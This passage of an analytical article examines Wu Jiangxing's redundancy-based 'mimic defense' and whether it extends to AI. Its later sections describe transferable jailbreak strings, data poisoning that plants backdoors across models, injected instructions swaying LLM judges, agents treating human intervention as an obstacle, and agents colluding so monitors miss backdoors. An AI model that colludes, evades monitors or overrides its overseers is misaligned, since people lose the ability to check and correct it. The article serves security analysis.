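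If a system used three arbiters, something would still have to compare their outputs. The Space Shuttle avoided this problem by having its computers send separate commands to the same hydraulic actuators, where the majority physically overpowered a faulty command. A web server has no equivalent way to resolve conflicting outputs physically.

Recent work makes the trusted part bigger. The survey describes schedulers that learn their strategy by trial and error, and warns that attackers could mislead them or poison their training. It suggests letting DHR tolerate errors by individual schedulers, which again requires something to judge between them.

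### Millions of attacks in Nanjing

The best-known evidence comes from the Qiangwang International Elite Challenge on Cyber Mimic Defense, a series of hacking contests in Nanjing. At the first contest, in May 2018, 22 teams made more than 500,000 attacks and the system blocked them all, according to The Nanjinger's *Nanjing “Elite Challenge” Tops for Chinese Cybersecurity*. Wu is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which co-sponsored the contest.

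Supporters give the most precise figures for the 2020 contest, but those figures differ. According to the 2026 survey, 40 teams attacked mimic industrial devices over 950,000 times across several days without disrupting service. The survey's source is a 2021 conference paper on industrial control by Dai and colleagues. *China-proposed cyber security mechanism blocks 2.8m attacks in 48 hours* (Zhang, 2020), a report in the state-owned *Global Times*, also gives 40 teams, from 14 countries, but 2.8 million attacks, none of them successful. The smaller figure may cover only the industrial devices.

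Neither source defines "attack". The total of 2.8 million in 48 hours works out to about one every two and a half seconds for each team, so most were probably automated requests. If the attacks had been independent random trials, 2.8 million failures would put the success rate below roughly one in a million. But repeating a request that doesn't work provides hardly more information than sending it once. Neither source mentions an ordinary, well-maintained system under the same attacks, so there is no way to tell how much of the result was due to DHR.

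The organizers also have an interest in the outcome. The 2021 contest took place at Purple Mountain Laboratories, one of Wu's two listed affiliations. The Shenzhen Key Laboratory of Information Theory and Future Network System supplied its own network product as a target, then announced in *MIN网络在“强网”拟态防御国际精英挑战赛中再次验证了其安全性* (2021) that the contest had "again verified" the product's security. CTFtime (2025), a website that tracks such contests, lists a first prize of 30,000 yuan, or roughly 4,000 dollars, for the 2025 final. Brokers have offered more than a million dollars for a single method of breaking into a phone, so a team that held a valuable unknown flaw would have had little reason to reveal it at the contest.

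The contests show that these products withstood attacks by skilled people with limited time, but not how a DHR system would fare against a patient attacker who can study it for a year, or one who has bribed a supplier.

### Injection tests, the 5G pilot and the price

Wu prefers what he calls white-box injection tests, in which testers plant a flaw in an executor and check whether the system suppresses its effect. This avoids relying on outsiders, who may never find the right flaw. *Security&safety issues and endogenous security for intelligent connected vehicles* (2024) reports 100 percent suppression of differential-mode disturbances. The survey cites a similar result from a 2023 magazine article on connected cars that Wu co-wrote.

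The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a differential-mode disturbance is by definition one that makes the outputs disagree, and a majority vote among three executors suppresses any single output that differs from the other two if the arbiter works. The tests are useful for checking that engineers built the arbiter correctly. They can't measure how often real flaws will affect two executors in the same way, because the testers decide in advance how many executors a flaw affects when they choose where to plant it.

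The most prominent deployment figures come from the core of China Mobile's 5G network, the central computers that connect calls and data. According to the 2026 survey, the protection used under 3 percent of its host machines' processor time and memory, and the service was available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. The survey's notes attribute the first figure to the company's pilot report and white paper, but the reference given is a conference paper from Bengaluru on 5G security risks that appears unrelated. The second figure has even weaker support, because the notes base it on evaluations of "analogous protection mechanisms" in other research. The survey also describes the system's deployment on about 200,000 virtual machines as a plan for 2025 in one place and as completed in another.

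The pilot also does not test the DHR architecture. It uses micro-segmentation, which restricts traffic between virtual machines so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach another. The survey describes plug-ins and a central manager, but no differently built executors voting on an answer. Running three executors takes roughly three times the computing power for the function they protect, so the 3 percent cannot be the overhead of DHR. A system can also remain highly available while an intruder copies its data unnoticed.

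Wu's estimate of under 20 percent extra cost for DHR itself comes from his own 2019 book. He says the cost depends heavily on how many functions a designer protects, which makes a single percentage hard to apply. Neither his estimate nor the 3 percent figure includes the cost of the staff needed to maintain several operating systems and investigate disagreements between them.

### Who else has looked?

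Few independent assessments exist, and most of those come from within the field. Fu and colleagues, at Southeast University in Nanjing, report that their scheduler makes a successful attack about one-twelfth as likely as the best earlier method does. Most of their evidence is from simulations, where the researchers decide which flaws the executors share. Zhang reports that mimic defense passed an online test by China's industry ministry in 2018, but gives no details of the test.

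The 2026 survey selected 85 of 852 documents for close analysis. Its reference list has no evident test of a DHR product by a laboratory outside China. The n-m-Variant prototype, which American researchers built, comes closest, but its design is only related to Wu's. Wu wrote in 2022 that industrial trials "remarkably meet theoretical expectations", but gave no figures. In *Cyber Resilience Enabled by Endogenous Security and Safety*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) recommended that China set up a quantifiable, verifiable and publicly credible system for testing and evaluation.

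## How does Wu apply the theory to artificial intelligence?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behavior from examples. Engineers choose its general form, then run a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until its answers fit the data. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text. Nobody writes down the rules such a model follows, so engineers can't check them for mistakes by reading them.

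Wu's theory suits learning systems better than ordinary software. Wu had already listed polluted data and exploitable algorithms among the "dark functions" in the *Engineering* paper. Developers can fix a buffer overflow, but they cannot remove a learning system's sensitivity to data, because a system that ignored its data would learn nothing. The claim that a flaw is inseparable from the function is therefore close to literally true here, although filtering the data reduces the danger.

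### From polluted data to a "science of construction"

A longer treatment, *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (Huang, Zheng and Shang, 2023), came from Wu's center in Zhengzhou and Fudan University in Shanghai. It applies the vocabulary of endogenous security to AI and to the "cognitive domain", meaning what people believe and how others influence it. Wu is not a named contributor, and the text refers to him as "Academician Wu", so it is better evidence of his school's thinking than of his own.

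Their remedy, "mimicry intelligence", uses AI agents that watch social media and then post, comment and debate in a humanlike style to counter false information. Some would act as followers and others as "roadblocks", and their content would agree with "mainstream values". Mimicry here means imitating people, which has little to do with comparing the outputs of parallel components, so the evidence for DHR does not apply. The public also needs protection from large numbers of humanlike accounts steering a debate.

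Wu's own recent statements on AI are short. Hefei University of Technology's *Academic Report Notices* (2025) announced an October talk by him on trustworthy AI systems, covering data privacy, adversarial attacks and robustness in large models. In *Opportunities and challenges of security and safety in AI-empowered ecological construction*, a January editorial for the journal *Security and Safety*, Wu (2026) extends the list across the whole life of an AI product, adding poisoned models, generated content that nobody can trace to its source, and robots whose decisions could cause physical harm. He warns that spreading AI without security risks "feeding a tiger only to be devoured by it".

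The editorial calls for "endogenous security design" for AI products but does not describe such a design. Wu also promises that the journal will reject "nomenclatural gimmicks" and "conceptual hype". It is fair to hold his own terms to that standard. Calling data poisoning an endogenous security problem is useful only if it leads to a new defense.

In October 2026, Wu turned to AI as the attacker in a speech at a security conference in Beijing. He said that autonomous AI-driven attacks are surpassing the abilities of human experts and that passive defense is struggling against them, according to 东方财富网's news report *邬江兴：AI驱动的智能自主攻击正在超越人类专家能力边界* (2026). He proposed a "science of construction" (构造的科学), which would make systems immune through their structure. Wu had already used the innate immunity of vertebrates as a model in the *Engineering* paper, because it clears most invading microbes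 without prior exposure to them.

The speech and the Hefei talk concern different problems. The first is protecting systems from AI-driven attacks, which may threaten even a bank that runs no AI. The second is protecting AI systems, such as a bank's chatbot, from attackers who may not use AI themselves. DHR was designed for the first problem. Whether it also solves the second depends on where the flaw is.

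### Making manufacturers responsible

Wu's policy proposals follow from his view that security should be part of design and manufacture. 邬, 季 and colleagues argue that makers of digital products gain by releasing early and patching later, since customers find it expensive to switch and users bear the losses. They hold that whoever designs or makes a product should be responsible for its security. They recommend binding standards, fines, exclusion from the market for serious offenders, and a Chinese trust label that government buyers would favor. They also note that China lacks security standards covering the whole life of AI products, and that most of its existing standards are only recommendations.

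The European Union has gone further by legislating. According to the timetable that 邬, 季 and colleagues describe, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and requires their products to be secure by design and by default from December 2027.

This policy fits the theory well in one respect. Wu wants protection whose effectiveness depends little or not at all on the operators' skill, and only the manufacturer can supply that. But if flaws cannot be eliminated, a regulator cannot fairly punish a company merely for having one. The regulator would have to ask whether the product limits the damage when a flaw is discovered. Wu, Ji and colleagues propose the white-box injection test as the "gold standard" for this. As with cars, such a test cannot measure how often real flaws affect several executors at once. Adopting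 it would also make access to the Chinese market depend on a test from Wu's own school, which is a good reason to have somebody else evaluate it first.

AI makes it harder to identify the manufacturer. A hospital's chatbot may use one company's model that a second company has trained further on medical text. It may also draw on documents the hospital supplies. If a falsified document leads the chatbot to recommend the wrong dose, both companies and the hospital helped make the product.

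### Problems of the model and problems beneath it

Huang and colleagues distinguish "common" endogenous problems of AI, which are in the ordinary software and hardware a model runs on, from "individual" ones. As examples of common problems, they cite a 2021 evaluation in which the Chinese security company 360 found more than 150 vulnerabilities in seven machine-learning frameworks (software libraries for building and running models) and over 200 more in their supply chains. They also cite flaws in Nvidia's graphics chips that researchers at the University of California, Riverside, disclosed in 2022.

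Individual problems belong to the model itself. An adversarial example is an input with small, carefully chosen changes that make the model misread it, such as a picture of a road sign with a few altered pixels. A model's backdoor is a hidden response to some trigger, such as an odd phrase. Data poisoning, which means tampering with the training examples, is one way to plant a backdoor. Wu uses a similar pair of terms when he writes of "individual or systemic security challenges in AI".

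DHR suits the common problems. Suppose a bank runs the same language model on three sets of machines, each with a different framework and a different maker's chips. The weights are identical, so the outputs should nearly match, and an attacker who exploits one framework will make one output differ. However, chips round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. The arbiter could therefore compare the probabilities each copy assigns to the next word, allow for rounding, and give all three the same word to continue from.

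This arrangement doesn't address the individual problems because all three machines use the same weights, so an adversarial example that works on one copy works on the others. Wu already concedes this exception for application software that runs on every executor, and the model is usually the most important part of an AI product.

Copies of one model share all its flaws, so the bank could instead use three different models, which share fewer. Their answers would be harder to compare than those of the copies, because different models seldom give the same answer in the same words. Privacy would also get worse if three companies supplied the models over the internet, since each company would receive the customer's question.

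### Can an arbiter compare free text?

Voting among different models works well when the answer is a label or a number, such as when three programs read the same speed-limit sign. It works much less well when a patient asks three chatbots whether a new painkiller is safe with blood-pressure tablets. One might say no, another yes for a few days, and the third might ask which tablets. All three replies could be reasonable, and even the same model may word its reply differently each time.

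Comparing such replies requires judging their meaning, which in practice usually takes another language model. Nobody can prove a language model correct, as engineers might do for a simple arbiter. The text it judges may also contain instructions planted to influence its verdict. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges favor answers from models similar to themselves.

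Comparing actions is more promising. An AI agent plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser or a payment service. If three agents propose to pay an invoice, an arbiter can compare the amount and account number exactly and hold the payment until two of them agree. This suits payments and valve settings better than long tasks. Three agents writing a program will take different but valid approaches within minutes, leaving few matching steps to compare.

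### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Even when outputs can be compared, voting works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for this in more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

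Suppose two models each get one in ten four-option questions wrong, and the system releases an answer only if they agree. If their errors are independent, the second model repeats a given mistake of the first about 3 percent of the time (a tenth times a third). But if the second model is wrong half the time when the first is wrong, and their answers match at the measured 60 percent when both are wrong, the comparison misses 30 percent of the first model's mistakes (half of 60 percent). The one-half figure is an assumption, but hard questions tend to be hard for every model.

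Different models also give similar answers in open-ended writing. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the replies compared it to either a river or a weaver. The AI-written programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues fit this pattern too. The most likely cause is that companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train on the output of each other's models. Voting still helps, but less than one would expect from the number of models.

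All these figures concern accidental mistakes. An attacker will search for an input that fools several models at once, and researchers have known since 2013 that adversarial examples made for one image-recognition network often fool another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found strings of odd characters that made small open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but rarely on Claude 2. The Claude 2 result is the best evidence here for Wu's approach, since it suggests that differences in training can stop an attack from spreading. But a defender would have to know in advance which models differ in the relevant way, which is hard to measure for attacks nobody has invented yet.

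Huang and colleagues describe defenses that combine several models as effective "to some extent". Earlier tests support this qualification. He, Wei and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that an attacker who knows about a combination of weak defenses can often beat all of them with one small change to an image.

Models from different companies can also share poisoned training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and found that about 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in any of them. Somebody who puts such documents on popular websites may plant the same backdoor in several companies' models, so that the executors that are supposed to check each other all contain it.

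### Does Wu address misaligned goals?

Wu's published statements on AI concern faults, attacks and misuse. They do not address an AI system that works as built, is not under attack, and still pursues something its makers did not want. He comes closest when he lists robots' autonomous decisions among the safety hazards, but he does not discuss the robots' goals.

Another Chinese academician, Fang Binxing, focuses on this problem. In a November 2026 speech reported by Guangming Online, he called it "derivative safety" (衍生安全) and said that its defining feature is unauthorized action by an AI agent, not a defect in the technology. Fang blames reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results. If the goal outweighs the constraints, the agent will treat human intervention as an obstacle. He proposes that an AI may plan but not rewrite its final goals, improve itself but not approve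 its own upgrades, use resources but not independently expand its control over them, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. Comparing outputs would not enforce these limits on authority.

Wu's definitions could be extended to cover misaligned AI. A goal that a model picked up by accident in training is an unexpected function alongside the designed one, so it counts as an endogenous security problem in the narrow sense. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of China's industry ministry, already uses the word this way. He called the possibility that agents' decisions run out of control an "endogenous" risk, *Economic Daily* reported in July 2026. But Wu and his colleagues also hold that such a problem normally needs an outside trigger, while an ordinary task may be enough to make a misaligned agent cause harm.

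The bigger obstacle is that the "relatively correct axiom" assumes no collusion. Web servers do not collude, but three AI agents with similar training might pursue the same unwanted goal without communicating, and the arbiter would then find that they agree. Capable agents might also recognize each other's work and let it pass.

Researchers outside China have studied this directly. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that a strong model might be trying to insert backdoors into code, and had either a weaker, trusted model or a second copy of the strong one check its work. To guard against collusion, they tested the second copy on code they knew contained backdoors, which would expose a copy that failed to report them. Like Wu, they tried to get safe results from a component they could not trust, but they tested for collusion, whereas DHR assumes it does not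 happen.

### What AI-driven attack does to DHR

According to *Economic Daily*, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, said in July 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had made finding vulnerabilities about a hundred times faster and cut the cost to less than a thousandth. Zhou sells security products and was arguing that China needs its own such tool. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides stronger evidence. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access. The result supports Wu's claim that AI is outgrowing defenses designed for human attackers, though the institute was not testing DHR.

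It also matters for DHR itself, because changing the set of executors delays an attacker only while the attacker lacks working attacks on most of the pool. If the pool has six versions and three run at once, the attacker needs to control at least two of those three.

| Versions in the pool the attacker can take over | Share of sets in which he controls a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 20% |
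| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 or 6 | 100% |

When each new attack takes a team of experts months, most attackers will stay near the top of this table, and manufacturers may patch one version before the team breaks the next. If AI needs only days, attackers can move down the table faster than patches arrive. The alarms still help if the defender reacts before the next attempt. An attacker with two usable attacks meets a set containing exactly one of the vulnerable versions 60 percent of the time, and a false answer from that version then exposes him.

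### Cheaper versions and cheaper proofs

AI also lowers the main cost of Wu's approach, which is building the same thing several times. The water company that could afford only one billing program could now have AI write three, so voting would protect application software again. AI could even replace the versions every week, so that an attack on last week's code might fail on this week's. That would go further than Wu's scheme, which reuses the same few versions from its pool.

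Shared mistakes limit the gain. If AI systems tend to misread a specification in the same way, as Ron and colleagues found, a new version every week would probably repeat the error. A company would also have to test each version and trust whatever wrote them. If one poisoned model writes all the versions, it can put the same backdoor in each, much as Thompson's doctored compiler could.

The same tools help defenders who prefer prevention. They can search a program for flaws before release, and they may make proofs of correctness like the one for seL4 affordable. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring such proofs into ordinary software development. He reasoned that an AI's mistakes in writing proofs do little harm because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Affordable proofs would make DHR's arbiter and scheduler more trustworthy,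 but they would also weaken the case for DHR, since a program proved correct has less need to be checked against two others.

Proofs will help least with the AI models themselves. A proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has one for "give good medical advice".
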